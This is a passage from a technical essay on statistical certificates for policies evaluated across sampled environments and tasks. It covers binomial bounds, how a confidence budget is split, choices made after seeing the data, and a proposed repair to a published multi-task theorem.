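Σ C(N, i) (1 − γ)^i γ^(N−i) − (1 − η) = Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i),

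where i runs from K to N on the left and from 0 to N − K on the right. The sum on the left is the chance that at least K of the N bounds hold. Subtracting 1 − η leaves the part of η that wrong bounds have not used, which is δ_s. The right-hand side is the sum that defines U, with N − K failures. The solution is therefore U(j; δ_s) with j = N − K.

In this theorem, the data determine the promised performance, which is the lowest of the N lower bounds, whereas in the task certificate the tester names a threshold B. ε depends only on N, γ and η, so the tester knows it before the first trial. Theorem 2 lets the tester discard the k worst environments and promise the lowest of the remaining bounds, which raises both the promised performance and ε.

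The promised performance is the lowest of the N bounds, so it depends on the data, and the proof must account for that. Suppose at least K of the bounds are correct. The promise is no higher than any of these correct bounds, and each correct bound is no higher than the true performance in its environment. The promise is therefore no higher than the lowest true performance among those K environments. This lowest value is greatest when the j = N − K environments left out are the j worst, so the promise is at most the true performance that ranks j + 1 from the bottom. The scenario approach with j discarded samples already limits the risk of promising the performance at that rank, and a lower promise is never riskier. The union bound then combines this limit with the chance that fewer than K bounds hold.

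The proof requires performance to be a single number, and the three authors point out that their results need not carry over to more dimensions. A tester who wants to promise both a success rate and a limit on energy use could not simply apply the theorem twice and combine the results into one claim. The counting argument avoids this problem when both thresholds are fixed in advance. An item is then bad if it misses either threshold, and β has to cover both of the item's bounds.

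The later form is Theorem 5.1 of the multi-task paper, which Schnitzer and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. The user fixes B, and ε solves

Σ C(n − k, i) (1 − β)^i β^(n−k−i) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i),

with i from K to n − k on the left and from 0 to n − K on the right. The notations correspond as follows.

| Quantity | Parametric environments | Multi-task paper |
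|---|---|---|
| Number of items, n | N | n |
| Per-item failure probability, β | γ | β |
| Total failure probability, δ | η | δ |
| Performance the certificate refers to | lowest retained bound | B, fixed by the user |
| Shortfall count, k | k, the number discarded | k(B) |
| Tolerated failures, j | N − k − K | n − k(B) − K |

The factor n + 1 accounts for choosing K after seeing the data. The left-hand sum includes only the n − k items that passed, and this step needs care because which items pass depends on the data.

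For the running example with β = 0.0001 and no shortfalls, Theorem 5.1 gives ε = 0.0715, while a tester who fixes j = 1 in advance gets 0.0328. The theorem allows a failure probability of only 0.01/201, or about 0.00005, for wrong bounds and sampling risk together. The chance of two or more wrong bounds is 0.0002, which exceeds that limit, so the calculation has to tolerate two wrong bounds and use a sampling share of less than 0.00005.

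For the theorem to give a useful result, its equation requires at least K bounds to hold with probability 1 − δ/(n + 1) or more. Schnitzer and colleagues state a weaker requirement of 1 − δ in their appendix, so a reader checking in advance should use the equation. In the example, at least 199 of the 200 bounds hold with probability 0.9998, which meets the appendix's condition of 0.99 but not the equation's condition of 0.99995.

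### The confidence budget and the choice of β

Schnitzer and colleagues describe δ as a "confidence budget". The term is helpful as long as one remembers that, once failures are tolerated, the amount deducted from δ is the probability of more than j wrong bounds, not β or nβ. β is a setting of the per-item bounds, and the deducted probability can be far smaller than nβ. With β = 0.0001, nβ is twice δ, but at j = 1 the deducted probability is only 2% of δ.

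This also explains their advice to choose β at or below about δ/n. At β = δ/n, the expected number of wrong bounds is at most δ. The probability of at least one wrong bound is then about δ, which would use up all of δ, but the probability of two or more is only about δ²/2. Tolerating one wrong bound therefore leaves almost all of δ for sampling, whatever n is. A much larger β forces the tester to tolerate more wrong bounds, while a smaller β lowers every per-item bound, though only slowly.

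The factor n + 1 complicates this result, because Theorem 5.1 can work with one tolerated failure only if δ²/2 is below about δ/(n + 1). For δ = 0.01, that means fewer than about 200 tasks. The running example is at this limit. At β = 0.00005, tolerating one failure would leave a sampling share of only 0.0000003, and tolerating two gives a better result, ε = 0.0714.

As β gets smaller, ε falls in jumps. With β = 0.000025, we need to tolerate only one failed bound, and ε falls to 0.0622. With β = 0.0000001, we can require all bounds to hold, and ε falls to 0.0508. A policy that is far above B on every task would benefit from these smaller values of β.

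This is consistent with the good results that Schnitzer and colleagues had with β ≈ δ/n. They varied β and δ for several numbers of tasks and trials, and plotted certificates across the whole range of thresholds. For most thresholds, some tasks are close to B, so lowering β adds shortfalls. A tester who cares about only one threshold, and has good reason to expect every task to clear it easily, should set β below δ/n.

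They advise fixing β before looking at the trials and searching over K afterwards. The search took an average of between 0.005 and 0.016 seconds per threshold, even with 200 tasks.

### Six models with unknown environments

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the earlier theorems on six standard models. These were the drone that flies past obstacles, two aircraft that must avoid a collision, a vehicle that loses contact with its controller, a betting game, a chain of states that the agent must climb, and Firewire, a protocol by which two connected devices choose a leader. In each model, one or more parameters, such as the chance of winning a bet, varied between environments. Neither the policy nor the certificate had access to the true parameter values.

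For five of the models, they drew 600 environments, trained policies on half of them and used the other 300 for the certificate. For Firewire, they used 150 environments for the certificate. They simulated up to a million runs per environment, with γ = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, then estimated the true risk on 1,000 fresh environments. The table shows the results for the best policy on each model, with none, five or ten of the worst environments discarded.

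| | None discarded | Five discarded | Ten discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified risk, 300 environments** | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| Drone | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Aircraft | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.046 |
| Vehicle | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| Betting game | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Chain | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| **Certified risk, 150 environments** | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.146 |
| Firewire | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.081 |

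Every certified risk is higher than the measured risk, by a factor of 5 to 14 when nothing is discarded. Most of that gap would remain even if every bound were correct. If the tester knew all 300 performances exactly, performance in a new environment would be worse than all of them with probability 1/301, or 0.0033, on average, which is close to the measured risk. A certificate must also allow for an unlucky draw, and requiring 99% confidence raises 0.0033 to 0.0152, even without estimation error.

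The allowance for wrong bounds accounts for the rest, and it seems to be larger than necessary. By our calculation, the equation in Theorem 1 gives 0.0221 with one tolerated failure, since the probability that two or more of the 300 bounds fail is only 0.0004. With two tolerated failures it gives 0.0277, which matches the published 0.027 if the last digit is dropped. Likewise, for Firewire, one tolerated failure would give 0.0435 and two give 0.0549, while the published figure is 0.055. Schnitzer and colleagues write that they try different values of K to find the tightest bound, so the published figures may come from a search that stopped one step early, though the certificates are valid either way.

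Discarding environments brings the certified and measured risks closer in relative terms. With ten discarded, the drone's certified risk is 0.075 and its measured risk is 0.057. The expected risk rises to 11/301, or 0.037, and a binomial bound is relatively tighter when the count is larger. For the same reason, tolerating two failures nearly doubles the certified risk when the sample has no shortfalls, but raises it by a much smaller proportion when the sample already has ten.

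The certified performance was also close to the true performance. For the vehicle, the certified success probability was 0.7767, and the lowest true probability among the 300 environments was 0.7854. With a million runs per environment, the per-item bounds are narrow even at γ = 0.0001. Few testers of physical machines could do that many runs.

### Policies for many tasks

The multi-task experiments used far fewer runs. In BridgeWorld, an agent on a grid must cross one of two slippery bridges. Schnitzer and colleagues compared a policy that always takes the left bridge with one that always takes the right. The chance of slipping varied between tasks, from 0.2 to 0.3 on the left bridge and from 0 to 0.2 on the right. For the simulated robots Cheetah and Walker, tasks differed in the robot's mass and body size. In Zones, each task was a different instruction to visit some coloured areas and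 avoid others in a prescribed order.

They repeated the sampling of tasks and trials ten times for each setting and compared the average certificate with a reference estimate from ten million runs per environment. The certified share of tasks that meet B was always below the reference but close to it, particularly where the policy was very reliable. In BridgeWorld, the right-bridge policy was safer and received better certificates.

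Ten repetitions are good evidence of how tight the certificates are, but hardly any evidence that they fail at most 1% of the time, so the reason to trust the 1% is the proof. A faulty procedure that failed in 5% of repetitions would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten without a failure. Averaging over the repetitions could also hide a single false certificate.

The number of tasks limits these certificates more than the number of trials does. The table below shows the smallest ε that a policy could achieve at β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01 if it never failed a trial. We calculated these values from the equation in Theorem 5.1. The middle column is for a tester who fixes the best j in advance.

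| Tasks | Exact knowledge | j fixed in advance | Theorem 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0880 | 0.1005 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.0450 | 0.0646 | 0.118 |
| 200 | 0.0228 | 0.0328 | 0.0715 |

With 50 tasks, the strongest guarantee the theorem can give is that about 80% of tasks meet the threshold. That is too weak for most safety purposes, and more trials on the same 50 tasks would not improve it.

Schnitzer and colleagues also compared the theorem with the interval models from their earlier work, on BridgeWorld and a larger version of it. With equal numbers of tasks and trials, bounds computed directly from the runs gave tighter certificates on both grids. The interval models became much more conservative on the larger grid, because the method has to divide each environment's failure probability among more transitions. The certificates computed from the runs stayed about as close to the reference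 on the larger grid as on the smaller one.

### Wrong certificates on a fixed test set

Older research on image classifiers uses the same count. An adversary can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee against such changes for a classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer.

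Here, each image is an item and each noisy copy is a trial. The method uses 100 copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound p on its probability. If p is above one half, no alteration smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Cohen and colleagues set the per-image failure probability, α, to 0.001, so the certified size for an image can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.1%.

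They then reported the fraction of test images that the classifier labelled correctly and certified up to a given size. For one size on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this was 49% of 500 images. They called the figure "approximate" because some of the certificates may be wrong. They left a correction for this out of the main results and described it as negligible.

A binomial calculation confirms their judgement. The claim covers only these 500 images, so all of δ = 0.01 can go to wrong certificates and none is needed for sampling risk. The probability that more than three of the 500 certificates are wrong is at most 0.0017, while the probability that more than two are wrong could be as high as 0.014, which exceeds δ. With 99% confidence, then, at most three are wrong and the true figure is at least 48.4%. A larger test set allows for more wrong certificates, but they make up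 a smaller share of it. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, at most 18 certificates would be wrong, or 0.18 percentage points.

Requiring all 500 certificates to hold instead would take α = 0.00002. With 100,000 trials per item, this would reduce the largest size the method can certify from 3.81σ to 3.70σ, or about 3%. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy changed little with α.

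Later papers on randomized smoothing commonly kept α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, and also reported the uncorrected fraction. This is harmless when comparing classifiers on the same images, but the error is much larger if readers apply the fraction to new images. If the 500 images are a random sample, the tolerated-failures formula with δ = 0.01 certifies only about 43%, six percentage points below the uncorrected fraction. Less than one of those points comes from wrong certificates, and the rest comes from testing only 500 images.

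## What may be chosen after seeing the data

These certificates are valid if the tester fixes β, j and B before seeing the data. If the tester computes several certificates and reports the one with the smallest ε, the probability that the reported certificate is false can exceed 1%. Each certificate is false for at most 1% of possible data sets, but different certificates may be false for different data sets, and choosing the smallest ε favours those whose ε is too small.

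Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes testing a classifier as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples and computes the binomial bound. Langford calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because a classifier with a high enough true error violates it exactly a fraction δ of the time. The bound therefore has no slack for a choice the learner makes after seeing the examples. The same is true of U(k; δ), which is Langford's bound with tasks in place of examples. How much a late choice raises the failure probability depends on how much the options' errors overlap.

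### The per-item failure probability

Suppose the tester computes six certificates for the running example, with β = 0.000025, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.01 and the best j for each, and reports the smallest ε. The union bound over the six certificates only limits the failure probability to 0.06. Counting the causes of failure separately lowers this limit to 0.025, which is still two and a half times what the user allowed. All six certificates use the same draw of tasks, so an unlucky draw, with probability at most 0.01, counts once. The chances of too many wrong bounds add up to the other 0.015.

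The tester can use data to choose β, as long as the certificate does not use the same data. A pilot on 20 of the 200 tasks would show roughly how many tasks lie close to B, but it would leave only 180 tasks for the certificate, which would raise the benchmark from 0.0228 to 0.0253.

Tasks already used in training can serve as a pilot, so no new ones are needed. For example, Schnitzer and colleagues could have used the parametric environments they trained on. A policy usually does better on tasks it has trained on, so such a pilot may understate how many tasks are close to B. The resulting β may then be a poor choice, which makes the certificate weaker but still valid.

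A tester with few tasks can also run the pilot on the same 200 tasks, using the first 100 trials on each. Because this pilot gives information about the draw of tasks, the tester has to fix δ_s before running it. With δ_s = 0.005, the tester may still use the pilot to choose between requiring every bound to hold at β = 0.000025 and tolerating one failure at β = 0.0005. The tester then computes the bounds from the other 900 trials on each task, so each bound is wrong with probability at most β whatever the pilot showed.

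### The number of tolerated failures

The 2024 theorem on parametric environments lets the user try every K and keep the best without correcting for the number tried. This is sound because its ε does not depend on the data, so the user can finish the search before the first trial. In Theorem 5.1 of the multi-task paper, the equation also contains the shortfall count k, and the best K may depend on k. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore apply the union bound to all n + 1 possible values of K and allow each a failure probability of δ/(n + 1). At β = 0.0001, this correction raises ε from 0.0328 to 0.0715 in the running example.

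Fixing j in advance avoids the penalty for choosing it after seeing the data, and the tester loses little by doing so. At β = 0.0001, tolerating one failure gives the smallest ε for every k. At β = 0.0005, tolerating one failure is best when few tasks fall short and tolerating two is best when many do, but even with 60 shortfalls the two values of ε differ by less than 0.003.

A tester who insists on searching could also get a much smaller ε than the theorem gives. Suppose the tester computes a certificate for every j, each with a total failure probability of δ/2, and keeps only the values of j that leave part of that δ/2 for sampling risk. If the number of wrong bounds is no larger than the smallest of these j, it is no larger than any of them. All the certificates also share the same draw of tasks, so an unlucky draw is a single event. The search can therefore go wrong in only two ways,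 each with probability at most δ/2. By our calculation, ε is then 0.0368, so most of the increase to 0.0715 is unnecessary if the tester wants to choose only j.

### The threshold

Testers will be most tempted to adjust the performance threshold. If the weakest of the 200 tasks turns out to have a performance of 0.93, a tester who planned to certify 0.9 will want to certify 0.93 instead.

The tester may do this if they planned from the start to promise the lowest performance in the sample. For known performances, this is the scenario approach with one variable, so ε is again 0.0228. More generally, the tester can fix a rank k in advance, promise the performance that has k sampled tasks below it, and report U(k; δ).

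The guarantee weakens if the tester also chooses the rank after seeing the data. Suppose the tester will promise either the lowest observed performance with ε = 0.0228 or the second lowest with ε = 0.0327, whichever looks better. Each claim alone is false with probability 0.01, but the probability that at least one is false is 0.016. Adding the third lowest as an option, with ε = 0.0414, raises that probability to about 0.021.

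To choose the threshold after seeing the data, the tester needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. The union bound provides this by giving each of the 201 possible shortfall counts a failure probability of δ/201. The DKW inequality, applied to tasks instead of trials, puts a one-sided band of width √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) above the observed share of tasks below each threshold. The values that follow assume that each task's performance is known.

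| How the tester chooses B | ε if no task falls short |
|---|---|
| One value, fixed before the data | 0.0228 |
| Lowest performance in the sample, as planned | 0.0228 |
| Any value, by the union bound over counts | 0.0483 |
| Any value, by the DKW band | 0.107 |

The DKW band does badly here because it has the same width at every threshold, although the count of shortfalls varies much less when shortfalls are rare. The band gives a smaller ε than the union bound once more than about a tenth of the sampled tasks fall short, but few safety certificates would be useful in that range.

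When the tester has only trials, choosing the threshold B after seeing the data affects only δ_s, the share of the failure probability assigned to sampling risk. A per-item bound is wrong if it exceeds the task's true performance, whatever the threshold, so the tester allows for wrong bounds once and spreads only δ_s over the possible counts. With β = 0.0001 and one tolerated failure, this raises ε from 0.0328 to 0.0609 if no task falls short.

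### Weights on a list of options

Equal shares are wasteful if the tester is far more likely to want some options than others. Before seeing the data, the tester can list the options and give option i a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to at most 1. Option i then gets a failure probability of δwᵢ. By the union bound, all the resulting certificates hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tester may pick any of them for any reason.

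Langford calls this device the Occam's Razor bound and uses it for classifiers chosen and evaluated on the same examples. The name refers to the practice of giving simpler classifiers more weight. Langford also proves that no one can improve the bound without additional information.

An option's weight affects its certificate only through a logarithm. With known performances and no shortfalls, ε is approximately

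(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/wᵢ))/n,

so with 200 tasks, halving an option's weight raises ε by about 0.0035. If the tester runs ten versions of a policy on the same tasks and wants to certify whichever does best, equal weights raise ε from 0.0228 to 0.0339. If the tester expects to certify B = 0.9 but might want 0.8 or 0.95, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give ε = 0.0239 at the favoured threshold and 0.0339 at the other two. The list may even be endless, because weights of 1/(i(i + 1)), that is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, sum to 1.

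The tester can divide less of the failure probability when the options share a source of error. For example, a tester may want to choose between a certificate that requires every per-item bound to hold and one that tolerates a single failure. Both depend on the same draw of tasks, so each can use the whole of δ_s = 0.005, and only the other 0.005 needs dividing. If the tester allots 0.003 of it to the first certificate and 0.002 to the second, a task needs 938 successes in 1,000 trials to reach B = 0.9 under the first and 932 under the second. Committing to one certificate before the trials would lower each pass mark by one success, to 937 and 931.

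### Stopping when the results are clear

Running exactly 1,000 trials on every task is inefficient. A few hundred may be enough for a task far above B, while a task just above B may need several thousand. But the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only if the number of trials does not depend on the results.

If a task has a true success rate of exactly 0.9 and a tester uses β = 0.01, the lower bound after 1,000 trials is wrong, meaning above 0.9, with probability about 0.01. A tester who runs another 1,000 trials whenever the first bound is not above 0.9, and recomputes the bound from all 2,000, gets a wrong bound at one of the two looks with probability about 0.017. A tester who kept adding trials and recomputing the bound forever would eventually get a wrong one with certainty.

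The tester can solve this problem with weights too, by assigning them to looks instead of options. If the ith look gets β/(i(i + 1)), the tester can look as often as they like. For β = 0.0001, the first look gets 0.00005, and a task needs 936 successes in its first 1,000 trials instead of 934.

A *confidence sequence* lets the tester check the results after every trial. It consists of one interval for each possible number of trials, and with probability at least 1 − β all of them contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop at any time, including as soon as the interval looks good enough.

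*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines confidence sequences with a Bonferroni correction. Its tool, DiSE, estimates how often a program meets a given condition on the inputs it receives in use. DiSE divides the inputs into regions along the program's branches. An automated solver tries to prove that the condition has the same truth value throughout a region, and DiSE runs the program on random inputs from regions the solver can't settle. It decides as it goes which region to work on and when to stop.

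Neither the number of runs in a region nor the number of regions is known in advance. Confidence sequences remain valid however many runs a region receives. The user caps the number of regions at K_max before the start, and the sequence for each region may fail with probability δ/K_max. The union bound then covers every region that DiSE might create, and raising the cap widens the intervals only slowly. If the probabilities of the regions also have to be estimated, Ray and Thakkar first split δ into one share for these probabilities and one for the rates within regions, then divide each share by K_max.

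In one experiment, the task was to decide whether the frequency of a high load was above or below a limit. Even when the frequency was very close to the limit, DiSE needed only about 520 runs, while plain random sampling had reached no decision after 200,000. Most of this improvement comes from the solver, which settles whole regions without sampling. On 126 programs from a software verification competition, DiSE gave a median half-width of 0.0030, compared with 0.0005 for plain sampling with a fixed number of runs, although DiSE determined the rate exactly for 59 programs and plain sampling for none. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of confidence sequences.

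In the task certificate, each of the 200 tasks would have its own confidence sequence with failure probability β. The formula for tolerated failures stays the same because each task's bound is still wrong with probability at most β when the tester stops. The tester can then move trials from tasks clearly above B to tasks near B.

When to stop drawing tasks is a separate choice, and the sampling share must cover it. Suppose the tester plans to look after 100 tasks and again after 200, and gives each look half of δ. With known performances and no shortfalls, the certificate is ε = 0.0516 at the first look or 0.0261 at the second. A tester who commits in advance to 200 tasks gets ε = 0.0228.

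### Wrong bounds among the retained items

In the proof of Theorem 5.1, the choice of which tasks to keep also depends on the data, and the factor n + 1 does not account for it. The proof discards the k tasks whose lower bounds are below B and counts wrong bounds only among the remaining n − k tasks. It treats each remaining bound as correct with probability at least 1 − β.

That would be right if the tester had picked the retained tasks without looking at their bounds. But the proof retains a task because its bound is high, and bounds that are too high are more likely to pass this selection. If a task's true performance is below B, its bound reaches B with probability at most β before the selection. Once such a task is retained, its bound is certainly wrong.

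The step comes from the 2024 theorem that lets the tester discard the worst environments. Its proof treats the discarded set as fixed, although the tester picks the environments with the lowest observed bounds. The proceedings version of the multi-task paper has the same wording as the preprint, so Schnitzer and colleagues did not fix the gap there.

An example with a large β shows that the theorem itself can fail. Let n = 200, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, and suppose every task in the population is just below B, so no task is safe. About 20 of the 200 bounds will reach B by mistake, which leaves k = 180. The theorem's equation treats each of those 20 bounds as wrong with probability 0.1, and so allows for at most nine wrong bounds. At least 11 of the sampled tasks are then counted as safe, which gives ε = 0.988. This certifies that at least 1.2% of all tasks meet B, although none does.

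The equation yields an ε below 1 whenever five or more bounds reach B by mistake. If each bound does so with probability 0.1, at least five are practically certain to, so a procedure that should err at most 1% of the time would err almost every time.

The repair is to count wrong bounds over all n items, as in the formula for a fixed j, because no selection has taken place among the 200 bounds as a whole. In the theorem's notation, the sum on the left becomes

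Σ C(n, i) (1 − β)^i β^(n−i), with i running from K + k to n,

and the rest of the equation stays as it is. In the example, the tester now has to tolerate at least 30 wrong bounds. Together with the 180 shortfalls, this exceeds the number of tasks, so ε is 1 and the tester certifies nothing.

At the values of β that Schnitzer and colleagues recommend, the repair changes ε very little. With no shortfalls, n − k equals n and the two equations are identical, so the running example's figure of 0.0715 is unchanged. With five shortfalls and β = 0.0001, both versions tolerate two wrong bounds, and ε changes by less than 0.0001. For 200 tasks at this β, the largest change is an increase of about 0.005, at thresholds where more than half of the tasks fall short, because the repaired equation has to tolerate two wrong bounds there instead of one. The paper's main experiments used β = 0.0001 and at most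 200 tasks, so their certificates would barely change.

By our calculation, the repaired theorem also lets a reader choose the threshold B after seeing the certificates. Schnitzer and colleagues state the theorem for one fixed B but plot certificates over a range of thresholds, which invites readers to choose a point on the curve. The repair's use of δ/(n + 1) already covers that choice. The true number of bad tasks in the sample can take n values below n, and for each of them the draw is unlucky with probability at most δ/(n + 1). Another δ/(n + 1) covers the chance of too many wrong bounds, which does not depend on the threshold. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with the repair the entire curve holds at 99% confidence.

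## Charging per-item failures to the risk level

All the certificates so far reserve part of δ for wrong bounds on any of the 200 tasks. But a wrong bound can make the certificate false only if the task is bad, meaning its true performance is below B, and bad tasks are rare in a population worth certifying.

The tester can leave δ whole by asking how often a randomly drawn task shows a shortfall. Bad tasks make up a fraction θ of the population, and each escapes notice with probability at most β. A drawn task therefore shows a shortfall with probability at least (1 − β)θ. The usual binomial bound limits this probability with the full δ, and dividing by 1 − β turns the result into a limit on θ:

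ε = U(k; δ)/(1 − β).

The case without shortfalls shows why this works. Each of the n tasks must then be either good or a bad one that escaped. The probability of this is at most 1 − (1 − β)θ for one task and at most (1 − (1 − β)θ)^n for all n. Setting the latter bound equal to δ and solving for θ gives the formula with k = 0.

### The proof

A sampled item is *caught* if it is bad and its lower bound is correct. Every caught item counts as a shortfall, so the shortfall count k is at least C, the number of caught items.

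A drawn item is bad with probability θ, and the bound for any bad item is correct with probability at least 1 − β. A drawn item is therefore both bad and caught with probability at least r = (1 − β)θ. Because the items are independent, for any number c, the probability that C ≤ c is at most the probability that a binomial variable with n draws and success probability r is at most c.

The certificate is false only if θ exceeds U(k; δ)/(1 − β), that is, if U(k; δ) < r. Let c be the largest count for which U(c; δ) < r. If there is no such count, the certificate cannot be false. Otherwise, because U rises with the count, a false certificate requires k ≤ c and hence C ≤ c. By the definition of U, a binomial variable with success chance U(c; δ) is at most c with probability exactly δ. This probability is smaller when the success chance is r, which is larger than U(c; δ), so the certificate is false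 with probability below δ.

The proof needs independent draws from the population, independent trials on different items, and a per-item bound that is valid for each given item. Validity on average over the population is not enough. Suppose 1% of tasks are bad, and a statistical model estimates each task's performance partly from the results on the others. The model could raise every bad task's estimate above B, hiding every shortfall from the tester, and still be right on 99% of tasks. Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds computed from a task's own trials avoid this problem. The proof by Schnitzer and colleagues for many tasks already assumes validity for each given task, so a tester can use their per-task bounds here unchanged.

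The proof does not require the same number of trials on every item. If item i gets mᵢ trials, its chance of being caught may differ from other items' chances but is still at least r. The tester could plan 500 trials on tasks that are slow to simulate and 2,000 on fast ones, provided the results do not influence these numbers. A tester who wants to adjust the numbers based on the results can use confidence sequences. An item then counts as caught if it is bad and its sequence's bounds always hold, which still has probability at least 1 − β for a bad item. The proof therefore holds even if the tester moves trials from one task to another during testing.

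### What the running example gains

The next table compares the undivided certificate with two of the divided ones for 200 tasks, 1,000 trials per task, δ = 0.01 and no shortfalls. The fourth column gives the number of successes a task needs for its Clopper–Pearson bound to reach B = 0.9.

| Certificate | β | Hoeffding margin | Successes needed | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bounds must hold, equal split | 0.000025 | 0.073 | 937 | 0.0261 |
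| One wrong bound tolerated | 0.0005 | 0.062 | 931 | 0.0362 |
| Undivided | 0.01 | 0.048 | 922 | 0.0230 |
| Undivided | 0.05 | 0.039 | 916 | 0.0240 |
| Undivided | 0.2 | 0.028 | 909 | 0.0285 |

With β = 0.01, the undivided certificate has a lower pass mark and a smaller ε than either divided one. Its ε is only 0.0002 above the benchmark for exactly known tasks. A tester who accepts the old margin of 0.073 could instead set β = 0.05 and run 283 trials per task rather than 1,000.

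The difference is greatest when many good tasks are close to the threshold. If every task has a true success rate of 0.94, the all-must-hold rule gives an ε of about 0.40, and tolerating one wrong bound lowers it to about 0.18. For the undivided certificate with β = 0.05, the expected number of shortfalls is about 0.2. Roughly four in five samples have no shortfalls, and ε is 0.0240 for those samples.

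A divided certificate counts a wrong bound either as a failure of the whole claim or as a hidden bad task. The undivided certificate gains because a wrong bound loses the tester only one task's evidence, and only if that task is bad. If 2.3% of the population is bad, a sample of 200 contains 4.6 bad tasks on average. At β = 0.01, the expected number that go undetected is at most 0.046.

For the same β, the undivided certificate is never weaker than a divided one with a fixed j. Suppose the divided certificate reports ε_d = U(k + j; δ_s). Suppose also that a fraction ε_d of the tasks in the population is bad and that each bound is wrong with probability β, independently of whether its task is bad. The sample can contain k or fewer caught tasks only if it has at most k + j bad tasks or more than j wrong bounds. The first has probability δ_s and the second δ − δ_s, so the probability of k or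 fewer caught tasks is at most δ. The number of caught tasks is binomial with success chance (1 − β)ε_d, and U(k; δ) is the success chance at which k or fewer has probability exactly δ. Therefore (1 − β)ε_d is at least U(k; δ), so ε_d is at least U(k; δ)/(1 − β), the value the undivided certificate reports.

At β = 0.0001, the undivided certificate gives 0.0228, against 0.0328 with one tolerated failure and 0.0715 by Theorem 5.1.

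### Choosing β when δ stays whole

A per-item failure probability of 5% applies only to tasks just below the threshold, so it is less reckless than it may seem in a certificate with 99% confidence. With a pass mark of 916 successes, a task with a true success rate just under 0.9 passes about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.89 passes about 0.4% of the time. The factor 1/(1 − β) allows for the worst case, in which every bad task is just below the threshold.

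Raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.0010 to ε and lowers the pass mark by six successes. A first shortfall adds about ten times as much to ε, so the change reduces ε on average if it has more than about a one in ten chance of preventing the only shortfall. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 adds another 0.0045, and for that increase to reduce ε on average, the chance must be nearly one half.

For graded outcomes, the tester can choose β by repeating the calculation behind the marginal-loss rule. This means minimising roughly (0.0228 + fw)/(1 − β), where f is again the density of tasks just above the effective threshold and w is the Hoeffding margin. The best β is about 0.02 if 0.1% of the tasks lie in a band of performance 0.01 wide, and about 0.12 if 1% do. In both cases, the quantity at β = 0.05 is within 0.002 of its minimum, so 0.05 is a reasonable default. It is a thousand times larger than δ/n,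 the value that suits a divided certificate.

The tester still has to fix β before seeing the trials.

### Promising the lowest observed bound

The same method works when the tester promises the lowest of the n lower bounds instead of naming B, as Schnitzer and colleagues do for parametric environments. Let b be the lowest performance level such that at least a fraction ε of the population is at or below it. The promise is too high only if it exceeds b, which requires all n lower bounds to exceed b. If a drawn environment's true performance is at or below b and its lower bound is correct, that bound is also at or below b. This happens with probability at least (1 − β)ε, so the chance that all n bounds exceed b is at most (1 − (1 − β)ε)^n. Setting ε = U(0; δ)/(1 − β) makes this limit equal to δ.

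For 300 environments, a per-environment failure probability of 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the result is 0.0152, compared with 0.027 in the published certificate. If the tester plans to discard the r worst environments and promise the lowest remaining bound, the formula uses U(r; δ). We calculated the undivided values below from the settings of the published experiments.

| Environments | Certificate | None discarded | Five discarded | Ten discarded |
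|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Published | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| 300 | Undivided | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| 150 | Published | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.146 |
| 150 | Undivided | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.130 |

All the undivided values remain above the risks that Schnitzer and colleagues measured on fresh environments. The improvement is largest with nothing discarded.

A larger failure probability per environment would also help with the drone model, where the method has to divide that probability among the transitions. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases ε only from 0.0152 to 0.0154. Each transition's interval then becomes about 13% narrower with the same simulation data, or keeps the same width with about a quarter less data.

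A tester who wants to choose B freely after seeing the results can assign a failure probability of δ/n to each shortfall count from 0 to n − 1. A count of k corresponds to promising the (k + 1)th-lowest bound. With 200 tasks, β = 0.01 and no shortfalls, ε is 0.0488. The divided certificate with one tolerated failure allows the same free choice of B but gives an ε of 0.0609, even with β = 0.0001.

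### Tests inside tests

In statistical model checking, the inequality behind the undivided bound dates from 2002. It comes from work on checking *nested* properties, which contain one probability inside another. Younes (2005), in *Ymer*, gives the example of a robot crossing a grid from one corner to the opposite one. The robot must arrive within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9. Along the way, it must always have at least an even chance of contacting its base station within the next nine time units.

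The software checks the outer probability by simulating many journeys and counting those that satisfy the condition. The condition itself contains an inner probability, and if the software also estimates this by simulation, it may misjudge a journey. Each journey is an item, and the inner simulations are its trials.

The inequality appears in the work of Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Let p be the true share of journeys that satisfy the condition. Suppose the inner test rejects a satisfactory journey with probability at most α′ and accepts an unsatisfactory one with probability at most β′. The probability that the software accepts a random journey then lies between

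p(1 − α′) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − β′).

Subtracting the upper limit from 1 gives a probability of at least (1 − p)(1 − β′) that the software rejects a journey. This is the inequality for shortfalls with θ replaced by 1 − p. Younes and Simmons also noted that the user can choose α′ and β′ independently of the error limits for the outer test, so the user does not need to divide the outer limits.

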